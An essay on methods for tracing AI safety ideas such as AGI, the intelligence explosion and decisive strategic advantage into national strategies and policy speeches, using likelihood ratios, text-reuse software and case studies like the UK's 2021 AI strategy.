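# Tracing AI Safety Concepts into National Strategy Documents and Investor Rhetoric

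## The ideas being traced and the claim about their influence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. From the 1950s on, a small number of mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers wrote about what might happen if someone built it. Some expected it soon, some expected it to improve itself very fast, and some thought that whoever had it first could gain lasting dominance. The AI safety community, meaning the researchers, writers, funders and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI, developed these ideas largely as warnings. Similar ideas now appear in government strategies, reports to the US Congress and companies' pitches to investors, and people disagree about whether the warnings are the reason.

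In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. Members of the effective altruism movement discussed the news online. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has paid for much AI safety research. One member wrote of crying about the news all day, said an arms race was about the least safe approach, and added that "we contributed to this". The commenter noted that many important people had read *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays on the coming of AGI, and that the work behind the essays predated Aschenbrenner's involvement. Aschenbrenner would probably not have written them without the community's ideas and mentors.

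Others in the discussion agreed with much of this but rejected the blame. They argued that nobody had made Aschenbrenner write about competition with China the way he did, and that although the atomic bomb also depended on the physicists of the 1930s, better norms among physicists might not have prevented it. A harsher commenter replied that a movement that had always tried to convince people AGI was imminent and immensely powerful had little right to act shocked when some of them decided to build it first. In response, someone asked what would have happened if nobody had said anything. A large part of the community had argued against talking publicly about AI's power, so not everyone was equally to blame.

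The disputed claim is that people who feared AGI may have led states and investors to pursue it by explaining why it would matter. Critics outside the movement make a stronger claim. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, holds that the ideas spread because "a well-resourced movement" has given them "money and access to power", and notes that a British government taskforce has included members with links to effective altruism. He also thinks the same ideas help AI companies justify their valuations, which gives the companies a reason to promote them even without the movement. He says these ideas explain Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but offers no document or testimony from Microsoft as evidence. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, likewise asserts that speculation about AI has wide practical consequences. Both may be right, but a lineage of ideas and some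 personal connections are far from enough to show that the ideas changed anyone's decisions.

### First statements

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems improving AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good gave it that name in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could do the same again, leaving human intelligence far behind. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Good had already described the mechanism in 1959, and in 1951 Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

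*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the founding text of the intelligence explosion, argued for building such a machine quickly. Its first sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." People who cite Good as an early prophet of danger tend to skip that sentence. An official or investor who had read Good but no later writers could have come away wanting to race.

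The term "artificial general intelligence" has two separate origins. The earliest known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Mark Gubrud used the term for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. He worried mainly about molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble products and copies of themselves, and thought that AGI would bring the same dangers faster. The paper already uses several terms found in later writing about AGI, including "Manhattan Project" (for nanotechnology), "decisive lead" and "explosion of intelligence". Gubrud doubted that any nation would gain a decisive lead, but he expected an arms race anyway because each rival would fear that another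 might.

The people who made the term popular seem not to have known about the paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin wanted a title for a book on powerful AI. He emailed friends for ideas, and the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The two editors used it for the book, and Goertzel heard about Gubrud only a few years later.

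Definitions of AGI have multiplied since. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, cites Gubrud's paper alongside OpenAI's 2018 charter, a 2024 scheme of "levels of AGI", and a press report of a financial definition agreed between Microsoft and OpenAI. This variation makes it harder to tell whether AGI has arrived, but it helps in tracing the idea because distinctive wording can point to a source. OpenAI's charter speaks of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", and a ministry's use of those words suggests what it has been reading. Superintelligence usually means more than AGI, namely AI far more capable than the best human minds in virtually every field. Since 29 September 2026, "Super Intelligence" has also been the US executive branch's required name for AI of any kind, so the word alone in a later federal document is hardly evidence of influence.

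The idea of lasting dominance got its standard name from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter called "Decisive Strategic Advantage?". A decisive strategic advantage means technological and other advantages large enough to let their holder "achieve complete world domination". This threshold is very high, and it changes over time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice today. The phrase can easily be used for any large military lead, and a document that uses it that way may not have been influenced by Bostrom.

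Readers immediately connected the idea with the atomic bomb. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant called the Manhattan Project "our canonical example" and suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities in the first year. Another found this implausible because the Soviet Union had recovered from far heavier losses in 1941 and 1942. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought a decisive advantage was likely only if capabilities jumped fast and took most of the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. On his view, the fear of losing everything to the first mover depends on an intelligence explosion or something like it, so an official who adopts the fear without that premise is missing part of the argument for it.

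AGI timelines, which are estimates of when AGI will arrive, are as old as the other ideas traced here. In a passage reproduced by organism.earth, a website that collects quotations, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The best-known recent forecast is a scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It observes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and sets out in detail how that might happen. The forecasters later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A strategy paper that reports 2027 as the date they expected is probably based on the title and overlooks the note.

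Forecasts also differ in the event they predict. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had shortened their estimates slightly again. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares Kokotajlo's date with two others. The investor Nathan Benaich predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining it. The LEAP panel of experts and forecasters had a median of 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost. Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 may come from the definitions.

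Recent evidence has also made short timelines look more plausible. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. An official who came to believe in short timelines during 2026 could have been persuaded by watching the systems improve.

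### Attention hazard

Bostrom had described the kind of harm that the distressed effective altruist had in mind well before *Superintelligence*. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that could cause harm or help somebody cause it. Sometimes a general idea is enough, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard. For example, the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. An attention hazard is the risk that comes from drawing attention to an idea or fact, even one already public. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm and does not know which is best, so a society that talks constantly about defending itself against viruses shortens his search.

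Good's argument has been in print since 1965, so "attention hazard" describes the charge against the AI safety community better than "idea hazard" does. But the charge differs from Bostrom's concept in two ways. First, Bostrom's searcher wants to do harm, whereas a government or an investment fund that pursues AGI wants security or money, and may think it is doing good. Second, Bostrom limits the concept to true information. One effective altruist compared the commission's proposal with the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles that alarmed Americans in the late 1950s and turned out not to exist. If talk of a Chinese race to AGI was wrong in the same way, it may have done great damage, but it was not an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

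Bostrom allowed that thinking about existential risk, his own field, could do more harm than good, though he liked to believe that on balance it reduces the risk. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the idea is valuable. This makes it harder to judge what would have happened had the idea not been spread. A community that tried and failed to keep quiet about AGI might have attracted more interest than one that talked.

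### Exposure, adoption and effect

The claim "we contributed to this" combines three claims that need separate proof: that an actor encountered the idea (exposure), that the actor came to hold or use it (adoption), and that the actor decided differently because of it (effect).

Exposure is the easiest to establish, since it often leaves a dated record, such as a footnote, a meeting log or a witness list. AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, so the senators who attended had encountered his views by that date. In November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of *Defense One*, a publication for people who work in defence, that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year because AI was speeding up research in a potentially "runaway loop". This is the mechanism Good described. A record of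 exposure doesn't show whether anyone was persuaded, or even paying attention. One effective altruist guessed that Ivanka Trump's sharing of *Situational Awareness* had mattered more than the whole commission report. Her post is good evidence that she knew of the essays, but very little evidence of what her father thought.

To show that an actor adopted an idea, a researcher needs the actor's own words or conduct, preferably including a sample from before the exposure, since someone who already held a view cannot have acquired it by hearing it later. Public words are imperfect evidence because people use ideas they do not believe. A text from Marine Corps University by Zweibelson defines "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as an artificial intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. Zweibelson has plainly adopted the vocabulary, but merges two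 terms that most writers in the field keep separate. A researcher would need other evidence to show that any Marine Corps plan or budget changed as a result.

Effect is the hardest to show, because it requires knowing what the actor would have done without the idea. Useful evidence includes drafts from before and after the actor encountered the idea, a record of the options the actor rejected, and the behaviour of similar actors who never encountered it. The idea must also have affected an actual decision, since an advisory body can adopt an idea and print it on the first page without any change in spending. Commenting on news of the commission's proposal, one reader asked how often Congress had carried out the commission's top recommendation.

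Any of the links can hold without the others. Legg apparently came up with the term "AGI" without knowing of Gubrud's use of it, so even an identical phrase does not prove contact. His case also shows why the origin of an idea and the channel that carried it should be traced separately. Goertzel says he spread the term around the world but did not coin it. Gubrud was an origin of the term but for years had almost no channel for spreading it. The safety organisation MIRI was a channel for the idea of an intelligence explosion, which it did not originate. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes Good's 1965 definition in full and credits him, so a staffer who learned of the intelligence explosion there would have got Good's idea through MIRI.

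Arguments about blame often confuse who first had an idea with who brought it to officials. The fact that Good and Gubrud wrote first doesn't clear the AI safety community if officials heard the idea only because the community repeated it. And if officials heard of AGI from company executives, the community isn't to blame just because its members wrote about it early and at length.

### Weighing evidence

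Evidence on these questions is nearly always partial, and some of it is worth much more than the rest. The likelihood ratio gives a way to say how much. It is the probability of finding a piece of evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the rival is true. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, then says how far the evidence should move an opinion:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

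Suppose that before reading a government report, a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that its drafters took their view of AGI from AI safety writers rather than reaching it some other way. The report contains the phrase "decisive strategic advantage". The researcher judges that drafters who borrowed from those writers would use the phrase with probability 0.6, and that other drafters, who might know it from ordinary military prose, would use it with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, which raises the odds of borrowing to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

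If the report had contained only the term "AGI", the evidence would be much weaker, because by 2024 almost anyone writing about advanced AI might use it. The probabilities could then be 0.9 and 0.75, a ratio of 1.2, which would raise the 20% to only about 23%. A thousand-page archive of such evidence can look impressive but still leave the question largely unsettled.

Missing evidence also counts. Suppose the report with the telling phrase cites no AI safety writer, and that this omission has a probability of 0.5 among reports that borrowed from AI safety writing and 0.95 among those that didn't. The ratio is about 0.53, which lowers the probability of borrowing from 60% to about 44%.

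The numbers are judgements, and another researcher may choose different ones, but the two can then see which number they disagree about. A researcher can multiply the ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. If one staffer pasted in a paragraph containing two telling phrases, the paragraph counts once. Each ratio also applies only to the question for which the researcher worked it out. In the example, the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" is strong evidence about where the drafters got their ideas. But the phrase is about as likely to appear whether or not the report influenced where any money went, so its likelihood ratio on the question of effect is close to 1.

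## Telling a borrowed phrase from an independent coinage

People who write about the same subject tend to use the same words, so most shared wording is not evidence of borrowing. A phrase is evidence that a writer borrowed from a source when writers who know the source use it far more often than writers who don't. This is the likelihood ratio again. The rate among writers who don't know the source matters most, because a phrase that few borrowers use can still be excellent evidence if almost nobody else uses it.

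### Rare phrases and common ones

"Decisive advantage" is a poor marker of borrowing. Military writers have used it for generations, so a defence paper on AI may contain it without having taken it from writing about AI. "Intelligence explosion" is a much better marker, because before Good's work hardly anyone had a reason to put the two words together.

Suppose a researcher starts with a 20% chance that the drafters of a defence paper took their view of AI from AI safety writers. The paper contains "decisive advantage". Perhaps 50% of drafters who had borrowed would use that phrase, and 40% of other drafters. Borrowers are then 1.25 times as likely to use it, which raises the 20% to about 24%. Now suppose the paper instead contains "intelligence explosion" in Good's sense. The phrase is so unusual that only one in five borrowers might use it, but perhaps only one in 200 other drafters would.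 Borrowers are then 40 times as likely to use it, which raises the 20% to about 91%.

The absence of the rare phrase is only weak evidence against borrowing. Four in five borrowers would omit it, and so would nearly everyone else, so its absence lowers the probability that a paper borrowed from 20% to about 17%.

The result depends mostly on the figure of one in 200, which a researcher should try to estimate by counting instead of guessing. One way is to search similar papers whose drafters had no known contact with AI safety writing. If 300 such papers contain no example, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, since the upper 95% limit after finding nothing is roughly three divided by the number of papers. At 1%, the ratio falls to 20 and the probability to 83%. The comparison papers should come from the same years as the paper in question, because a phrase becomes weaker evidence of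 contact with AI safety writing once it spreads, and somebody who writes "intelligence explosion" today may have picked it up from a newspaper.

The phrase also has to mean what it means in the source. In a defence ministry, "intelligence" usually means information about an enemy, so an officer who complains of an "intelligence explosion" may mean only that there are too many satellite images to review. "Decisive strategic advantage" is rarer than "decisive advantage", but its meaning needs checking too. The ratio should be well above the 6 of the earlier example if the passage is about a lead that would let one country dominate the world, but close to 1 if it is about control of the air over a strait.

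Even a good marker may identify only a group of writers. "Intelligence explosion" goes back to Good, but MIRI, Bostrom and many others repeated it. To tell them apart, a researcher needs something peculiar to one of them, which often appears in the surrounding text. *Artificial Intelligence Underestimated* (Broersma, 2020), a master's thesis by a Dutch major at the US Marine Corps' staff college, uses "superintelligence", "artificial general intelligence" and "Singularity" within a few lines of its preface. By 2020 Broersma could have picked up any of these from films and magazines. But he also defines intelligence as "the ability to accomplish complex goals", which is the physicist Max Tegmark's definition, and he credits Tegmark. Even without the credit, the definition would have pointed to Tegmark, and the other terms around it would have made a coincidence less plausible.

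The four expressions count as one piece of evidence because they tend to appear together, even among people who got them from a film. The researcher should ask how often unconnected writers use all four.

### Finding reused passages by computer

A person can search a few dozen documents for telling phrases. For thousands, researchers use software that detects text reuse, which is wording copied or adapted from another document. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2015) applied it to the US Congress, where few bills become law but many laws contain passages from bills that failed. They collected all 28,891 published versions of the 11,081 bills from the 2009–10 Congress and split them into 119,704 distinct sections.

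Comparing each section closely with every other would have meant 7.2 billion comparisons, so Wilkerson and colleagues first looked for pairs worth comparing. They used software to split each section into overlapping strings of ten words, a length that two drafters rarely match by chance. With strings of three words, for example, "the risk of extinction from AI" would give "the risk of", "risk of extinction", "of extinction from" and "extinction from AI". The researchers dropped strings that appeared only once, since these match nothing, and strings that recurred more than 100 times, since these are probably standard legal language. They kept only pairs of sections that shared at least five strings, which left about 1.6 million pairs.

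The next step is to line up the two texts in each pair. A borrower usually changes a few words, so the software has to tolerate differences, and it has to ignore the unrelated text on either side. Mullen, in *Text Alignment*, illustrates the problem with an invented piece of literary criticism that quotes *Measure for Measure*. The essay as a whole is nothing like the play, but one stretch of it matches one stretch of the play closely. The Smith-Waterman algorithm, which came from genetics, finds the best-matching stretch. It fills in a grid with one text along each side, using the rule

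H(i, j) = the largest of: 0; H(i−1, j−1) + s; the best score that ends in a gap

where H(i, j) is the score of the best alignment ending at character i of one text and character j of the other, and s is the score for comparing those two characters. Since H never goes below zero, an alignment can start afresh anywhere, and unrelated text before it costs nothing. The software then finds the highest score in the grid and works back from there to a zero, which marks where the matching stretch begins.

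Wilkerson and colleagues gave 2 points for a matching character and −1 for a mismatch. For a gap, where one text has words that the other lacks, they subtracted 5 points plus half a point for each character in the gap. With these values, "decisive strategic advantage" scores 56 against itself, because it has 28 characters including spaces. Against "decisive advantage" it scores 26, because the 18 matching characters add 36 points and the ten-character gap subtracts 10.

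A high score can still come from boilerplate, such as a clause that sets up a commission or requires a report. To see how well the scores picked out shared policy ideas, three people read 3,400 alignments involving the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and found a shared idea in about 16% of them. Wilkerson and colleagues then trained one program to recognise boilerplate and another to predict shared ideas from the alignment score. On alignments not used in training, the second program found 97% of the shared ideas, but only 65% of the pairs it flagged contained one. Most of the false alarms were boilerplate that the first program had missed, so the researchers labelled 2,000 more alignments to improve it.

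Of the health law's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of earlier bills. The article reports 204 such bills in its results but 232 in its discussion. Only four of the bills had become law on their own. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the bills, although every Republican in Congress opposed the health law. One match was a provision requiring employers to give nursing mothers time and a private place to express milk. Jeff Merkley in the Senate and Carolyn Maloney in the House had introduced the earliest bills with that language, and Maloney's website confirmed that the provision was theirs.

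The confirmation matters because the software shows only that two passages are alike. Wilkerson and colleagues say that text reuse cannot establish causality, and that their claims about influence rested on assumptions and on evidence from outside the texts. Researchers can also mistake the direction of copying. Most laws are published as bills months before they pass, so another bill with the same passage may have copied it from the future law. The direction was unusually easy to establish for the health law because the Senate had put its text into a bill about mortgages for service members, which had not previously dealt with health care.

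A search also can't find a source outside the collection. The health law's best-known provision, the requirement to buy insurance, first appeared in Congress in Republican bills of 1993. A collection that starts in 2009 doesn't contain those bills, so a researcher could easily mistake its earliest match for the origin. Anyone tracing AGI through government documents faces the same problem, probably in a worse form, because much of what officials read is in emails, slides and private briefings. Some of what reaches them is public, though, such as testimony at congressional hearings. *Using Ideas As My Maps*, a dissertation, uses text reuse to connect that testimony with the language of later bills, which is close to the kind of search the AGI question needs.

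### Shared errors and the order of dates

Editors of ancient texts have long used shared errors to work out which manuscripts descend from which. If two scribes skip the same line, they probably worked from the same faulty copy, or one copied from the other. The error has to be one that two people would be unlikely to make separately. Shared correct readings don't show descent, because two scribes who both write the right word may each have had a good copy.

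The same rule applies to AI strategy. Two papers may both say that AI progress depends on computing power because it is true. If both misquote the same forecast in the same way, or give the same wrong year for Good's article, one probably used the other or both used a common source. A shared odd definition of AGI is almost as good evidence of borrowing as a shared error, since writers are unlikely to arrive at it independently. The American commission's muddled 2024 definition of AGI is therefore useful for tracing borrowed language.

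Some errors are so common that two writers can easily make them independently. Broersma's preface describes a future superintelligence that outsmarts any human at everything, and the next sentence refers to it as "this artificial general intelligence". Zweibelson's text, also from Marine Corps University, conflates the same two terms. Newcomers to the subject confuse them all the time, so the shared confusion is only weak evidence of a connection, such as a common teacher.

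Dates can rule out a source if the supposed borrower wrote first. The relevant dates are those of writing, because texts are often written before they are published, and drafts circulate. When Wilkerson and colleagues looked beyond the health law, they compared laws with other bills as first introduced, so they missed one of the main bills behind the Dodd-Frank financial reform, which had no introduced version.

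Finding a phrase in an earlier text does not prove that a later writer borrowed it from that text. The later writer may have coined it independently, as Legg apparently did with "artificial general intelligence", or both texts may have taken it from a shared source, as two newspapers do when they print the same press release.

### A known borrowing as a test

It helps to try a method on a case where the answer is certain. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement with a long list of signatories. The sentence, given in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, then president of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, quoted the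 whole sentence in her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament. She credited "leading AI developers, academics and experts" and did not name the organisation. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a review of academic writing on existential risk from AI, identify the Center's warning as her source.

Software with the settings that worked for bills would miss this. The sentence has 22 words, which give 13 overlapping ten-word strings, enough to pass the first stage. But its roughly 140 characters score only about 280 points, and Wilkerson and colleagues discarded matches scoring below 1,046, which takes at least 523 matching characters to reach. They also kept only passages containing "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended", which mark a grant of legal authority, and the extinction statement uses "should". If the researcher had filled the collection with news reports of the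 statement, the rule against strings that recur more than 100 times might also have removed it as boilerplate.

The settings suited long passages of statute, but a search for borrowed ideas in speeches and strategies needs its own, chosen by testing against known borrowings. A researcher can lower the threshold until the search finds von der Leyen's quotation and a few dozen others like it, then read a sample of the remaining results to see how many are false matches.

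The match shows that whoever wrote the speech had encountered the sentence. Von der Leyen also adopted the warning publicly, since she introduced it by telling the Parliament not to underestimate "the very real threats". It is unclear how the sentence reached her. Her staff might have seen the press release, a newspaper, or a letter from one of the signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence came from a safety organisation, but she invoked developers and academics to give it weight.

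Bareis and colleagues use the speech as evidence that the story of catastrophic AI is already "materializing in policy decisions", but a quotation alone can't show that. The Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act, the main law she mentioned in the same passage, long before the statement existed. The extinction warning is more likely to have prompted her call for a global panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, but only earlier drafts or the people involved could show whether it did.

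### Paraphrase and translation

Suppose a speechwriter had rewritten the statement as "Keeping AI from wiping out humanity deserves as much effort as stopping the next pandemic or a nuclear war." This version has the same content but shares no ten-word string with the original. A human reader might still recognise the source from the choice of comparisons. Pandemics and nuclear war are natural examples of global danger, but so is climate change, which the Center's sentence leaves out. A paraphraser tends to keep the list, so repeating its noticeable omission is evidence of borrowing, rather like repeating an error.

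Governments reword even their own commitments. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) states the same commitment twice, once in a summary table and once in a list of actions. Both versions open with the same ten words, "Work with national security, defence, and leading researchers to understand". One then continues with public sector actions that can "safely advance AI and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and the other with how to "anticipate and prevent" them. Wilkerson and colleagues' software would not have paired the two versions, because it required five shared ten-word strings and these have only one.

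Translation makes borrowed phrases even harder to detect, because a program that compares strings can treat two versions of the same speech as unrelated. Von der Leyen's speech opened with the approaching European elections. The official German version, *Rede von Präsidentin von der Leyen zur Lage der Union 2023*, has "in weniger als 300 Tagen" (in less than 300 days), and the French, *Discours sur l'état de l'Union 2023 de la Présidente von der Leyen*, has "Dans un peu moins de 300 jours" (in a little less than 300 days). The same institution issued both versions on the same day, but only the number matches, and the meaning differs slightly.

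Researchers can translate everything into one language before comparing, or look for what survives translation, such as names, figures and the order of a list. Translation can hide real matches, and it can also create false ones, because a translator may choose the standard English term where the original was vaguer. For example, the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI.

Other software compares meanings by turning each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can catch a speechwriter's paraphrase and often a German version too, but it will also pair two people who came to fear human extinction from AI without reading each other. A ten-word match is strong evidence of borrowing because independent writers rarely produce one. They often agree in meaning, though, so matches in meaning are best treated as a list of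 passages for someone to read.

### The UK's 2021 strategy

The same strategy also contains one of the earliest commitments by a major government on AGI. In the section on long-term development, the government says it takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. "Aligned" is a technical term here, used in AI safety writing for a system whose goals match what people want.

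The phrase is too short for text-reuse software, so the case for borrowing rests on the tests for a diagnostic phrase. It uses "aligned" in the technical sense, whereas in ordinary political English the word describes countries or policies. The UK government also uses related language elsewhere. It mentions "non-human-aligned systems", promises to steer AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction", and plans to assess "long term AI safety". Drafters who knew only the general public worry about clever machines would be very unlikely to produce all of this wording.

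British politicians had met the idea of dangerous AI well before 2021. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, recall that the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that full AI could end the human race. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and decided that the real risks were "far more mundane". A year later Boris Johnson, as prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". Exposure to this general idea could explain why a government worried about AI, but hardly why it worried about whether AGI was aligned.

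The footnotes to the UK government's *National AI Strategy* make it almost certain that its language about human-aligned AI was borrowed. In a single sentence on non-human-aligned systems, the strategy cites two works on the danger of advanced AI: an article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Russell's book *Human Compatible*. For the promise of a human-aligned direction, it cites a paper on AI ethics by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Somebody involved in the drafting therefore knew the safety literature, or at least knew which works to cite.

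The exact wording is harder to trace. In the closing paragraph of *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) describe the danger as deploying "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives". They trace the problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960 and do not use the word "aligned" there. Writers on AI safety usually say "misaligned" or "unaligned". "Non-aligned" is unusual, and a British official might sooner associate it with the countries that stayed out of the Cold War blocs. The drafter may have understood the concept and made up the adjective, or an editor may have changed it. Either way, the phrase looks more like somebody's own summary of an idea than a copied sentence.

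Members of the effective altruism movement noticed at once. One comment on their forum opened, *It's great that they explicitly mention A(G)I Safety and Catastrophic Risks*. This shows that people who used the vocabulary every day recognised it, but they are also the people most likely to see their own influence in it.

The strategy came out in September 2021, before ChatGPT, the extinction statement and *Situational Awareness*, so none of these can have supplied the wording. The main candidates, including Bostrom, Russell and anyone who had read them, remain possible. The wording doesn't show how far the idea spread inside government. The strategy did assign the Office for AI to coordinate work on long-term risks, but Ritchie and colleagues judge that the regulatory focus stayed mainly on bias, transparency and jobs.

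The most promising place to look for the drafter's source is the evidence the government collected. The government credits its AI Council, a group of outside experts, with a central role in gathering that evidence, through a roadmap published in January 2021 and a survey run with the Alan Turing Institute. If "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" appeared in a submission or briefing from before September 2021, the unusual adjective would be much stronger evidence of a link between that document and the strategy than a dozen mentions of AGI.

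## Counting mentions and following citations in government documents

The UK's phrase about "non-aligned" AGI shows that one team of drafters knew the vocabulary in 2021, but not how common the vocabulary was in other governments or when it spread. To find that out, researchers collect many documents, count how many use such language, and follow footnotes to the sources officials cite. Both methods cover far more documents than close reading. But officials use words in their own ways and seldom say where an idea came from, so the results need a good deal of checking.

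### Choosing the documents

If researchers build a collection of documents, or corpus, by searching for "AGI", every document in it will mention AGI, so they can't measure what share of government documents do. They should instead choose documents by a rule unrelated to the idea they are tracing. For example, they could include every national AI strategy since 2017, or every executive order on AI, whether or not it mentions AGI.

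The term "national AI strategy" needs a definition. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, surveyed existing AI strategy documents for the think tank RAND to draw lessons for an American strategy that would cover AI up to AGI and superintelligence. They also set out six model strategies to aid thinking about it. They think the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists useful steps for the short and medium term, but that the larger job of developing a comprehensive national strategy gets little attention. A strict definition might therefore exclude the most important American document on the subject. Most researchers would include it, but they should settle the rule before they count. An instructive selection is enough for a survey meant to draw lessons, but a count needs every document that fits the rule.

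The mix of documents also affects the counts. An executive order is short and legal, a strategy is long and promotional, and a hearing is a conversation among people who may disagree. If Congress holds many more AI hearings one year, mentions of AGI in a mixed corpus will rise even if nobody has changed their mind. Counting each type of document separately is safer.

Ready-made collections save months of work. Editors of AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policies, tag each text by the risks and remedies it covers, and a second editor checks the tags. The entry for President Biden's order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has nine tags for risk factors and 22 for governance strategies, but it is marked as not yet checked by a second editor. According to another notice, the plain-text copy may omit footnotes, which hardly affects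 word counts but means that anyone following citations has to use the original.

### What to count

The number of mentions is the easiest figure to get, but one enthusiastic drafter can inflate it. Suppose a corpus has 50 strategies from 2021 and 50 from 2025. One of the 2021 strategies mentions AGI ten times, and 20 of the 2025 strategies mention it once each. Mentions have only doubled, but the share of documents that mention AGI has risen from 2% to 40%. The share is the better measure of how far an idea has spread. Mentions per thousand words are useful for measuring how prominent the subject is in a document.

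Neither figure shows what the drafters thought. The 2018 House of Lords report that played down superintelligent machines still counts as mentioning them. A strategy that promises to build AGI, one that warns about it and one that calls it a fantasy each add one to the total. The researcher has to read each passage and record its position, which is usually possible because there are few passages.

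### Following citations

Footnotes are more direct evidence, and databases now let researchers search them in bulk. Overton collects policy documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks. Its software picks out the references in each document and matches them to records of scholarly papers and other policy documents. A researcher can list the policy documents that cite an article on AI safety, or the sources that a strategy cites. The researcher can also follow a chain, such as a ministry citing a think tank report that cites the article. Chains are weaker evidence than they look, because the ministry may have cited the report only for a figure on chip exports.

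Software matches citations to journal articles most reliably, since these have standard titles and identifiers, but a lot of AI safety writing appeared elsewhere. Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on a website. The UK's 2021 strategy cites two works on the danger of advanced AI in its footnotes, a magazine article and a book for general readers, and a search confined to journals would miss both.

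A larger problem is that official strategies cite very little. Academics cite to give credit and to let readers check their claims, but a government's statement of policy gets its authority from the office that issues it. Naming an outside writer can look like an endorsement. Several departments usually have to clear a draft, and any of them can strike out a name. Officials also don't footnote meetings or private briefings. Presidents do cite the legal authority for their executive orders, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) explains.

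A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that an idea had no influence. Suppose that 90% of strategies whose drafters borrowed from AI safety writers cite none of them, and that 98% of other strategies also cite none. A missing citation then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.92, which lowers a 20% chance of borrowing to 19%. A citation has a ratio of 10% to 2%, or 5, which raises the 20% chance to 56%. The earlier example gave a missing citation more weight, which is reasonable for a long report with endnotes, such as the American commission's, but not for a presidential order.

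### A survey of Congress by language model

Members of Congress rarely write strategies, but they make many public statements. In January 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an attempt to analyze what every current member had said about AI. The author had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for the statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on three scales: how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a risk to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their position. The author plotted these scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress. The exercise cost a few hundred dollars.

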